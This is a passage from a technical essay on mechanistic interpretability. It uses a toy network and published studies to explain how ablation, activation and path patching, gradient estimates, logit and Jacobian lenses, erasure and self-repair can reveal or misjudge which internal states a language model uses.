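Here m is some measure of the output, such as the probability of the right answer, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the value and lets the rest of the run proceed. Networks are unusually good subjects for such experiments. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers can intervene at any point in a network, as precisely as they like, and repeat the experiment exactly.

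The effect depends on the choice of z₂. *Zero ablation* sets the state to zero, *mean ablation* sets it to its average over many inputs, and *resample ablation* gives it the value it has on another input. Suppose the toy network had a fourth slot, d, that step 1 sets to 5 for every input and that no later step changes. Its output would then be 2x + 5, which is 7 when x is 1. If x is 0 as often as it is 1, ablating a or d straight after step 1 gives these outputs for x = 1:

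| Replacement value | Output after replacing a | Output after replacing d |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 2 |
| Mean | 6 | 7 |
| Value from the run with x = 0 | 5 | 7 |

Zero ablation shows what the network would do if the state contributed nothing, and by this test d matters a great deal. Mean ablation shows what depends on the difference between the state's value on this input and its average value, and resample ablation shows what depends on the difference between this input and another one. Because d never varies, it is irrelevant by both of these tests. An explanation of why the output is 7 should mention d, but an explanation of how the output depends on x can leave it out. Similarly, replacing massive activations with their averages shows whether their variation matters, but not whether the network needs them.

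Mean ablation can also produce a value that never occurs in an ordinary run. The slot a is always 0 or 1, so no later step normally receives its mean of 0.5. In a real network, unusual values can disturb later layers in misleading ways. Resample ablation uses a value that the network does produce, so it comes closer to meeting the matching requirement of Craver and colleagues, but its result depends on which other input the researcher picks.

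### Patching in both directions

In activation patching, researchers choose the other input deliberately. Millière and Buckner explain the procedure with two prompts. The researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is", which it completes with "Paris", and saves its activations. The same model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". The researcher then reruns the Germany prompt, replacing one component's activation with the one saved from the France run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information the model uses to choose its answer.

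Researchers usually call the run with the behaviour they want to explain the *clean* run and the other one the *corrupted* run. Copying a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state alone is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted state into the clean run tests whether the clean state it replaces is necessary for the behaviour.

The usual measure for the restoring direction is the recovery:

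recovery = (M_patched − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

M is a number computed from the output, often the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and the wrong token. A recovery of 1 means the patch restored the behaviour completely, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative value means it moved the output further from the clean one. If the clean and corrupted outputs are nearly the same, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is not very informative. Barez and colleagues give a version that averages the recovery over many pairs of inputs.

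In the original toy network, without d, let x = 1 be the clean input and x = 0 the corrupted one. The clean output is 2 and the corrupted output is 0. To test a, we copy its clean value of 1 into the corrupted run straight after step 1. Step 2 then writes 2 into b, step 3 erases a, and the output is 2:

recovery of a = (2 − 0) / (2 − 0) = 1

To test c, we copy its clean value of 3 into the corrupted run at the same moment. Step 3 subtracts the 3 again, and the output is still 0:

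recovery of c = (0 − 0) / (2 − 0) = 0

Copying the clean value of b after step 2 also gives a recovery of 1, so the recoveries of a and b add up to 2. Two states on the same path can each restore the whole behaviour, so recovery does not measure a state's share of the credit.

In this network the opposite patches, which put corrupted values into the clean run, give the same verdicts. But sufficiency and necessity can come apart. Suppose step 1 also writes x into a second slot, a′, and step 3 erases that slot too. Step 2 could combine the two slots in different ways:

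| What step 2 writes into b | Output when we restore a alone in the corrupted run | Output when we corrupt a alone in the clean run | Verdict on a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the larger of a and a′ | 2 | 2 | sufficient, not necessary |
| Twice the product of a and a′ | 0 | 0 | necessary, not sufficient |

In both versions, step 2 reads *a* and uses it. Patching in only one direction would miss the role of *a* in one of them. In real networks, a state's role can be similarly hard to detect when later components compensate for its removal.

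Both verdicts also depend on the pair of inputs, because patching can only show the role of something that differs between them. The prompts about France and Germany are both about capitals, so a state that records only this will be the same in both runs, and patching it will change nothing. A pair such as "The capital of France is" and "The currency of France is" could reveal that state, but not the states that record the country. "Sufficient" also means sufficient given everything else that the corrupted run supplies.

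Researchers can combine probing with patching by copying only part of an activation vector from one run to another. Barez and colleagues describe experiments that train a probe for a property, then replace the part of the activation that lies along the probe's directions with the corresponding part from another run. If the output changes accordingly, the network uses the information that the probe found. Using the same directions for both steps allows a more direct comparison between what someone can read from a state and how that state affects the output.

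### Timing and path patching

Changing an internal state, or "patching" it, can affect the output only before later steps have used that state. So when a patch has no effect, the state may be irrelevant, or the patch may have come too late. In a transformer, researchers therefore patch the residual stream at many layers and token positions.

Timing matters because different steps read the same state at different moments. An ordinary patch after step 1 changes *a* for every later step, so it doesn't show which of those steps the effect goes through. *Path patching* shows this by changing only what one component receives from another.

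In the toy network, the value that step 1 writes into a has three routes to the output. Step 2 reads it, step 3 reads it, and the slot itself is part of the final sum. The value in c has only the last two routes. In the following table, x is 0 and one route at a time carries the value from the run with x = 1:

| Route that carries the clean value | Output | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| a to step 2, and from there to b | 2 | 1 |
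| a straight to the final sum | 1 | 0.5 |
| a to the subtraction in step 3 | −1 | −0.5 |
| c straight to the final sum | 3 | 1.5 |
| c to the subtraction in step 3 | −3 | −1.5 |

The recoveries for the routes from a add up to 1, and those for the routes from c add up to 0, which matches the ordinary patches. The match is exact only because every step in this network is linear. The net effect of a comes through b, since the table shows that its other two routes cancel.

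It also shows how path patching can mislead a researcher who tests too few routes. Each route from c has a larger effect than the route from a to b, so a researcher who tested only c's route to the final sum would conclude that c matters more than a. An effect along one route isn't enough to make a state functionally relevant, because another route may cancel that effect every time.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

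A large model has far too many routes for anyone to test them all by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the work with a program that starts at the output, patches each connection in turn and discards those with an effect below a chosen threshold. But as Barez and colleagues point out, each connection needs its own forward pass. *Edge attribution patching* is a faster method that estimates the effects from derivatives:

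estimated effect = ∂M/∂h · (h_clean − h_corrupted)

The derivative ∂M/∂h, or gradient, shows how much the output measure M would change for a very small change in the activation h. Multiplying it by the actual difference in h between the runs estimates how much a patch would change M. The method needs two forward passes to record the activations and one backward pass to compute the derivatives for all the connections at once.

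The same calculation works for whole states. In the toy network, the output rises by 2 for each unit added to a after step 1, and changing c has no effect. The runs differ by 1 in a and by 3 in c, so the estimates are 2 × 1 = 2 for a and 0 × 3 = 0 for c. Both are exact, again because the network is linear.

Real networks are not linear, so the derivative at one point can poorly predict the effect of a larger change. Suppose step 2 makes b equal to 20a until b reaches 2, and holds it at 2 for any larger a. For inputs of 0 and 1, this network gives the same outputs as before, and patching a still changes the output by 2. But in the clean run, where a is 1, b has reached its limit, so the derivative and the estimated effect are both 0. In the corrupted run, where a is 0, the derivative is 20 and the estimate is ten times too large.

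Estimates also go wrong when one state's effect depends on the value of another. In the version where b is twice the product of a and a′, both slots are 0 in the corrupted run, so changing either one alone does not change the output, and both derivatives are 0. The estimated effect of restoring both slots is therefore 0, but restoring them brings the output back to 2.

One remedy, used in a variant called EAP-IG, is to average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean run. In the example with the limit, the derivative is 20 for the first tenth of the way and 0 after that, so the average is 2, which is correct. In the example with the product, the average is 1 for each slot, and the two estimates add up to the true joint effect of 2. The extra points take more computation, and an average over only a few may still be inaccurate.

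Researchers can check the estimates by running some of the actual patches. Barez and colleagues propose measuring both the correlation between estimated and actual effects and the average size of the error. Reporting both makes sense because estimates that are all ten times too large would still correlate perfectly with the actual effects. They would be good enough for choosing which states to patch, but not for judging how much any of them matters.

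Gradients can also help researchers read a state by its effects instead of its contents. An older technique, the logit lens, treats the residual stream at a middle layer as if it were the final one, to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. In the toy network, this means adding up the slots early. For x = 1, they add up to 4 after step 1, which is wrong because c inflates the sum. The Jacobian lens, which Barez and colleagues attribute to Gurnee and colleagues (2026), first multiplies the stream by the average derivative of the final stream with respect to the current one. In the toy network, this gives c a weight of 0 and turns the 1 in a into the 2 that will end up in b, so the reading after step 1 is 2, the true output.

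In real models, the method works best in a middle range of layers, which in Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the model. The method averages over many prompts, so it indicates what a state of this kind tends to do. To find out what the state did in a particular run, researchers still have to intervene in that run.

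## Does a state count if it is erased before the output?

The toy network's final slots contain no trace of a, but a belongs in the explanation because step 2 used it before step 3 erased it. So erasure alone doesn't exclude a state. But it makes a state's role easy to misjudge, because some popular methods measure that role by what the state would contribute if it lasted to the end.

### Erasure in a small transformer

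Elhage and colleagues had seen only hints that transformers clear space in their residual streams. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) documented a clear case in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. They studied GELU-4L, the four-layer language model that Neel Nanda had trained on web text and Python code. They use "erasure" to mean that one component writes a vector to the stream, later components read it, and another component then removes it by adding its negative.

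To follow a vector w through the network, they measured how much of it the stream r contains at each later point:

projection ratio = (r · w) / ‖w‖²

A ratio of 1 means all of w is present, and 0 means none of it is. In the toy network, with slots ordered a, b, c, step 1 writes (0, 0, 3) to c. The stream is then (1, 0, 3), so the ratio is 9/9 = 1. After step 3, the stream is (0, 2, 0) and the ratio is 0. The vector that step 3 adds, (−1, 0, −3), has a ratio of −1, and a negative ratio like this indicates an eraser.

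Janiak and colleagues ran GELU-4L on 300 random samples of its training data and computed the ratio for every component. One attention head in the first layer stood out. The ratio for its output was about 1 when it wrote to the stream and stayed there through the second layer, but fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of what the first-layer head had written. In a quarter of cases, they removed more than 112%.

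Two components might write opposite vectors only because both respond to the same text. To test whether the six heads respond to the first head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from what the six heads used to compute their values, but left it in the stream. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on the heads reading what the first head wrote. Most of this erasure therefore works like step 3 of the toy network, which reads c and subtracts it.

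We don't yet know whether the first head's output is more like a or c. The output stays in the stream throughout the second layer, so any component there could have used it. Heads in the second and third layers also compute keys and values from the stream before the erasure, and these remain in the cache afterwards. But nobody has shown which component, if any, depends on the information. To find out, someone would have to change the first head's output and let the rest of the run proceed. The study covers only one head in one small model, so we can't tell from it how common erasure is.

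### Why direct credit misleads

Direct logit attribution is a quick way to estimate what each component contributes to a prediction. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token. To compute it, the model multiplies the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one row u for each token. The stream is a sum, so apart from a rescaling step the score is a sum too:

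logit = u · h_0 + u · o_1 + u · o_2 + …

Here h_0 is the embedding and o_i is the vector that component i wrote. The method treats each component's term as its contribution. The terms add up to the right total, but each one includes only the component's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later components.

In the toy network the output is the plain sum of the slots, so the direct credit for a write is just the number written. For x = 1:

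| Write | Direct credit | Fall in the output if we remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 writes a | 1 | 2 |
| Step 1 writes c | 3 | 0 |
| Step 2 writes b | 2 | 2 |
| Step 3 subtracts from a | −1 | −1 |
| Step 3 subtracts from c | −3 | −3 |

The credits add up to the output, 2. But c gets 3 units although it contributes nothing, and a gets only 1 although the output would be 0 without it.

The same thing happens in GELU-4L. At every position in 30 text samples, Janiak and colleagues calculated the first head's apparent contribution to the difference in score between the model's two most likely next tokens. They compared this with the apparent contribution of the six erasing heads, counting only the part of their output that depended on the first head. The two were strongly negatively correlated (−0.702), and on average the erasing heads removed about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution.

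They also wrote four prompts on which the method gives the first head substantial credit for the right answer. One begins "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", and the model's score for "bottom" is 1.07 units higher than for "top". The right answers for the other three are "State" after "Michigan", "Church" after "Seventh-day Adventist", and a double underscore in a piece of Python code. The researchers then replaced the head's input with unrelated text, 300 times for each prompt, and its credit hardly changed. When they did the same to other heads that had received high credit, the credit changed a great deal, as it should if a head is responding to the prompt.

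Janiak and colleagues conclude that the first head doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. The replacement experiment alone doesn't quite show this. It shows that the head isn't using the prompt to choose between the two words, but the head could still push towards "bottom" by a constant amount, just as the constant slot d in the earlier example added 5 to every output. The erasure measurements provide the evidence that most of the push never reaches the output. Together, the two results make a good case against treating the head's direct attribution score as a measure of its actual contribution. The researchers recommend checking direct attribution with activation patching and with prompts that have different right answers.

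### Cancelling pairs

Removing c from the toy network was a reliable test because step 3 reads c. When c is 0, step 3 subtracts 0. Now suppose that step 3 no longer looks at c and instead subtracts 3x, which it computes from the input. In an ordinary run the slots take exactly the same values as before, but the network responds differently to interventions. These are the outputs for x = 1:

| What we remove | Eraser reads c | Eraser computes 3x from the input |
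|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| c | 2 | −1 |
| The eraser of c | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

In the new version, the network doubles its input as long as c and the eraser match, and it still does so when both are removed. If c alone is removed, the eraser still subtracts 3 with no c to cancel, so the output falls to −1. Someone who ran only that experiment would wrongly conclude that the network needs c to double its input.

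We therefore have to intervene on both at once to see that the pair contributes nothing. Removing each one separately and adding the effects happens to work in the new version, where the effects are −3 and +3. In the original version the effects are 0 and +3, which suggests that removing both would raise the output by 3, but it changes nothing. The effect of removing the eraser depends on whether c is there, and we can't discover this by intervening on only one of them.

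If patching in a state restores more than the whole behaviour, another state may normally offset it. For example, if we copy c = 3 from the run with x = 1 into the run with x = 0, the new network outputs 3, a recovery of 1.5. Copying the eraser's −3 instead gives a recovery of −1.5, and copying both gives 0.

On the account of Craver and colleagues, c seems to be a component of the new network's doubling mechanism, since it lies on a causal path from the input to the output. But c and the eraser together are a sterile effect. An explanation of the doubling can leave out both, or mention both and add that they cancel. It can't include just one, because c without the eraser would imply an output of 5, and the eraser without c would imply −1. So when parts of a network cancel, we sometimes have to decide whether a group of states belongs in the explanation, rather than judge each state separately.

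Joint interventions take a lot of compute because a model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three or more. The projection ratio identifies components that write in opposite directions, so researchers can start with those.

### Reading the stream layer by layer

Direct logit attribution uses one component's addition to the stream, while the logit lens described earlier uses the whole stream at a middle layer. Applying the lens at each layer gives a series of words that often look like steps towards the answer. People find these words interesting because they may appear in neither the prompt nor the output.

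Three versions of this idea differ in how they treat the layers that remain. The logit lens ignores them. The tuned lens trains a linear map for each layer so that its reading matches the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses the average derivative described earlier, J_ℓ, as its map:

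lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, "norm" is the rescaling step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The average covers 1,000 prompts and the current and all later token positions, so the reading lists words that a state tends to make the model output now or later. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Training a map to predict the output can credit the wrong state. After step 1 of the toy network, a is x and c is 3x, and a trained lens has to predict the output 2x from them. Many pairs of weights fit, and if training finds the smallest, the reading is 0.2a + 0.6c. For x = 1 this gives the correct output, 2, but 1.8 of it comes from c. Gurnee and colleagues make a related criticism of the tuned lens in real models, saying that it relies on correlation and tends to skip ahead to the final answer instead of showing the intermediate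 steps.

The Jacobian lens avoids this mistake in the original toy network because its weight for c is 0. But in the version whose eraser computes 3x from the input, the derivative of the output with respect to c is 1, and the reading after step 1 is 5 instead of 2. The lens doesn't account for anything outside the slots that later cancels c.

### English-like states in multilingual models

A model can answer a Chinese question in Chinese with no English in the prompt or the answer, but Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, decoded English-like states from multilingual models as the models processed text in other languages. Decoding these states does not show whether later layers use them.

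Gurnee and colleagues later tested this by intervention in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked it in Chinese for the opposite of 小, "small", and it answered 大, "big". In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens listed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. The researchers then exchanged these for "long" and "longer". Each word has a lens vector, the direction in the stream that tends to make the model say it. To swap a source word for a target word, they put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and computed

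q = V⁺h

h_patched = h + V(σ(q) − q)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, q contains the amounts of the two vectors in the state h, and σ swaps those amounts. The part of h outside the two directions doesn't change. After the swap, the model answered 长 ("long"). So the directions associated with the English words in the readout affect a Chinese answer.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English" in its middle layers. Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, raises two doubts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is that the readout may favour English tokens. A token's score is the product of its vector with the stream, so tokens with longer vectors get more extreme scores. If English tokens have slightly longer vectors than Chinese ones, they'll rank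 at the top more often even when the state is equally related to both languages.

His other doubt also affects the intervention. The vectors for "big" and 大 probably overlap a good deal and differ mainly in a part that indicates the language. Suppose both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6. If the stream contains only the Chinese vector, removing its component along the English one also lowers the score for the Chinese word by 36% (0.6²). Swapping English words could then work partly because it changes the Chinese word.

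Nanda and two colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. For comparison, they also read and swapped the Chinese tokens. They count the multilingual result as replicated for both the reading and the swap. Nanda thinks Claude probably represents things in English by default, but suspects Chinese models use a mixture.

The safer conclusion is that the model uses a state that several languages share and that is close to the vectors for English words. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports a compatible finding from earlier work at Anthropic, where the same prompt in three languages produced similar circuits. The swap does not show that the shared state is English, because a language-neutral state that happened to resemble the English vectors would give the same result.

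### The step from Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the model both works out that Dallas is in Texas, then recalls the capital of Texas, and uses a learned association that links Dallas and "capital" directly to Austin.

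The researchers began with a more elaborate readout. They trained a replacement model that imitates the original but uses features in place of MLP neurons. A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers treat as one unit, usually because it tracks one property of the input. They then used the replacement model to build an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another on this prompt, leaving out the weaker influences. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to make "Austin" a more likely output. The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses the Texas features.

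Lindsey and colleagues stress that a graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, and they tested it by changing features in the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those that prepare the model to say a capital, and the model named other state capitals. To test the Texas step itself, they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas run and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

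This is good evidence that later layers use the Texas state, because the answer changed to the one expected from a two-step process. It doesn't show how much of the usual preference for Austin comes through Texas and how much through the shortcut. Another concern is that the researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that experiments keep activities in their ordinary range. Some agreement between the graph and the experiments is also guaranteed, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's answers. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the Dallas success may not be typical.

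The "Sacramento" result has another possible explanation. Nanda considers it for a similar case, in which a model names the capital of the country that makes champagne. The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the sum of two others:

Paris ≈ France + capital city

The model could then find "France" and "capital city" in parallel and add them. Replacing France with China would produce Beijing, even though the model never used France to look anything up. France would still contribute to the answer, but as one of two parts of the sum rather than as an earlier step. Texas and Austin could be related in the same way.

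Timing can help distinguish these explanations. If France is an earlier step, swapping it should work at layers where swapping the answer doesn't work yet. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two kinds of swap on two-step questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. One question asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the readout but in neither the question nor the answer, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping in a random alternative produced the answer that matched it 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

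Nanda finds the timing result persuasive for Claude. But in Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. He suspects his questions were too easy and that many involved linearly related pairs like France and Paris. An intermediate word in a readout may therefore mark an actual step for some models and questions but not others.

### Displayed but not used

Gurnee and colleagues argue more broadly that the states the Jacobian lens reveals have a function in language models similar to that of a global workspace in the brain. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. They use the term J-space for the states that a small number of lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can combine to form.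 The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the stream.

In one experiment, researchers built a vector for the unspoken intermediate concept in each of 90 two-step questions. They did this without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept. They then split each vector into a J-space part, which carried only 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the J-space at its normal values, the answer changed as predicted in only 6% of cases.

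The larger part of the vector had the smaller effect, much as c is larger than a. The drop to 6% suggests that the remainder works mainly by changing the J-space in later layers, and a likewise works only by changing b. The drop therefore doesn't exclude the remainder from the explanation.

The clearest separation between what the lens displays and what the model uses comes from an experiment with eight short passages, each in a language that the text doesn't name. The model's tasks included naming the language, naming a famous author who wrote in it, continuing the text, and saying whether the passage switched languages partway through. For a Spanish passage, the lens displayed "Spanish" in every task. The researchers then replaced the model's internal representation of Spanish with that of French at the tokens of the question. The model now answered "French" when asked for the language,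 and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

A second experiment, with eleven passages, was about the number of characters in a line, which a model needs in order to break lines at the right width. While the model was breaking lines, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

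| Task | Does the lens display the information? | Does the swap change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | yes | yes |
| Name an author in that language | yes | yes |
| Continue the passage | yes | no |
| Notice a switch of language | yes | no |
| Break lines at the right width | no | no |
| State the length of a line | yes | yes |

So the same displayed state can be a component for one task and irrelevant to another, even on the same passage. The lens can also miss a state the model uses. The model must have some record of the line's length, since it breaks lines correctly, but the lens doesn't display it.

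The negative results have limits. The swap for Spanish covered only the question's tokens, so the model could still attend to the unchanged states in the passage while continuing it. The experiment shows that the model didn't need the "Spanish" state at the question's tokens, but not that it never uses such a state to write Spanish.

Another objection is that the positive results are circular. Gurnee and colleagues chose the lens vectors because they affect the model's output, so it's no surprise that changing them changes the output. This objection is fair for the experiments in which the model simply reports a word, and the researchers expected that link. It is weaker when replacing "spider" with "ant" makes the model output "6". The lens vector for "ant" was chosen for its tendency to produce "ant", so something in the later layers had to turn it into a number of legs.

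A workspace also has to make one state available to many processes. To test this, the researchers swapped one concept for another, such as France for China, in prompts that asked for different things, such as a capital, a language or a continent. The answer changed to match the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. This shows that several processes can read some of these states, but it is weaker support for a general workspace, and the researchers who commented on the paper disagree about how well the comparison with the brain holds. Nanda accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory but leaves open whether it resembles a global workspace. His team also failed to reproduce the paper's results on arithmetic and on planning rhymes, though he says that their own mistakes or a weaker model could explain this.

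Most of the failed swaps involved concepts that the lens had barely displayed beforehand. Number words did particularly badly. Gurnee and colleagues say this may be because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them by vectors that don't line up with the lens vectors for number words. In the second case, the swap would have missed a state that the model was using.

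## When do interventions give the wrong answer?

Some of the failed swaps in Claude may have missed a state the model was using. Removing a state can leave the output unchanged because another part of the network takes over its function. An intervention can also wrongly suggest that a state matters, if the effect occurs only because the intervention puts the network in a condition that never arises in ordinary runs.

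### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller (2024) explains the first problem in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so someone who imagines removing one rock at a time will conclude that neither broke the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a hypothetical variant, called preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's can hit it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken it instead.

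Both cases can arise in the toy network if we add a backup slot, d. (The constant slot in the ablation example had the same letter but a different role.) Step 2 now writes b = 2 × max(a, d), and step 3 erases d along with a and c. In the overdetermined version, step 1 always writes d = x. In the preempted version, d stays at 0 unless a is missing after step 1, in which case the network writes d = x before step 2 begins. These are the outputs for x = 1:

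| What we remove before step 2 | Overdetermined version | Preempted version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| a | 2 | 2 |
| d | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The two columns are identical, so these experiments can't distinguish the two versions. In the ordinary run, however, d is 1 in the overdetermined version and 0 in the preempted one. An explanation of the ordinary output should therefore mention d only for the overdetermined version.

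Here, restoring a state reveals more than removing it, as it did when step 2 used the larger of two slots. If we copy a = 1 into the run with x = 0, both versions output 2. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends the point to circuits made of OR and AND gates. Corrupting states can't recover all the inputs to an OR gate, which needs only one of them, and restoring states can't recover all the inputs to an AND gate, which needs every one. Most methods for finding circuits rely mainly on corruption, so they tend to miss redundant causes.

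Preemption is easier to discover than overdetermination once a researcher has found the first cause. As Mueller points out, the researcher can remove that cause and look for components that now matter. With overdetermination, removing any single component has no effect, so the researcher has to search through groups of components. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components that promote the same output usually have effects that add together, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

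### Holding the backup still

Restoring a in another run shows that a can produce the output, but not that it did so in this one. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a theory of actual causation for questions about what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. Roughly, in Halpern's later version, a state X caused an outcome if changing X would have changed the outcome while some chosen set of other states, W, kept the values they actually had:

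output(X = x′, W = w) ≠ actual output

Here x′ is a value that X did not have, and w stands for the actual values of W. The set W can be empty, and X must not include anything unnecessary.

In the preempted version, d was 0. If we hold it at 0 and remove a, the output falls from 2 to 0, so a is a cause. In the overdetermined version, d was 1. If we hold it at 1 and remove a, the output stays at 2, so under Halpern's later definition a and d are a cause only together. The definition Halpern and Pearl published in 2005 sometimes lets us hold a state at a value it did not have. Here we can set d to 0, which makes each state a cause by itself. Under either definition, both states belong in the explanation.

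Holding states fixed can also give a part credit it does not deserve. In the original toy network, removing c leaves the output at 2. But if we hold the eraser's contribution at its actual value of −3 while removing c, the output falls to −1. By Halpern's definition, c is therefore a cause of the output, although it is a sterile effect in the doubling of x. This is formally the same as holding d at 0, since both interventions stop a later part from responding to the removal.

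One more experiment separates the two cases:

| State we remove | Output if the later part can respond | Output if we hold the later part at its actual value | Output if we remove the later part too |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, with backup d | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| c, with its eraser | 2 | −1 | 2 |

An idle backup has an actual value of 0, so holding it at that value has the same effect as removing it. But the eraser is active in the ordinary run, so holding it at −3 causes the same mismatch as when it computed 3x from the input.

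A sensible rule for explaining behaviour is that we may hold a later part fixed to block a response that did not occur in the ordinary run. If the later part was already responding to the state, we should also remove both together before giving the state any credit. This rule is stricter than Halpern's definition, which answers a somewhat different question. We can understand how the network doubles its input without knowing that c kept the output from being −1, given that the eraser subtracted 3.

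### Self-repair in language models

Language models often compensate for the loss of a component within the same run, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added directly to the score of the model's preferred answer.

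For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the preferred answer's score by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though later layers also lost whatever they read from it. In one example, after attention layer 18 was removed, attention layer 20 contributed much more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

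The Chinchilla model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, which had been suggested as the cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favour networks that can compensate, but they did not test this. They also suggest using Halpern's work to decide whether the original layer or the compensating one is responsible for an output.

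Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used general text instead of factual prompts. They tested several model families, with a million tokens for many of the models, and measured

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's direct contribution.

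Part of the effect comes from the rescaling step before the output, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies what remains. Suppose the right token's score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the rescaling amplifies the rest by 2%. The new score is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has compensated for the missing head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat this as a rough figure.

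Another part comes from neurons that erase some of what an earlier component wrote. If a component adds 1 to a score and a later neuron reads this and subtracts 0.7, removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases that Rushing and Nanda examined, though the neuron differed between prompts.

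Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer improves it. Several heads may then be able to do the same job. The first to do it leaves a signal that it is done, and later heads do it only if that signal is missing. This would be preemption, as in the toy network. However, Rushing and Nanda note that some kinds of head, including induction heads, don't seem to have such backups.

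### Idle backups and active counterweights

An idle backup and an eraser can both make removing a component look harmless. We can leave an idle backup out of an explanation of the ordinary output, but leaving out an eraser neuron that subtracts 0.7 would get the size of the output wrong. Recent experiments suggest that much of what looks like backup behaviour involves components that were already active before the removal.

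Erasure is common in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma but not GPT-2 or Phi, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged roughly −0.2 across about 100,000 tokens. Layers further apart did not usually oppose each other. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution made the next layer's correction change to match. The paper suggests that layers write candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If so, many short-lived states are candidates that were later removed, although the similarity scores alone don't show whether anything used a candidate before its removal.

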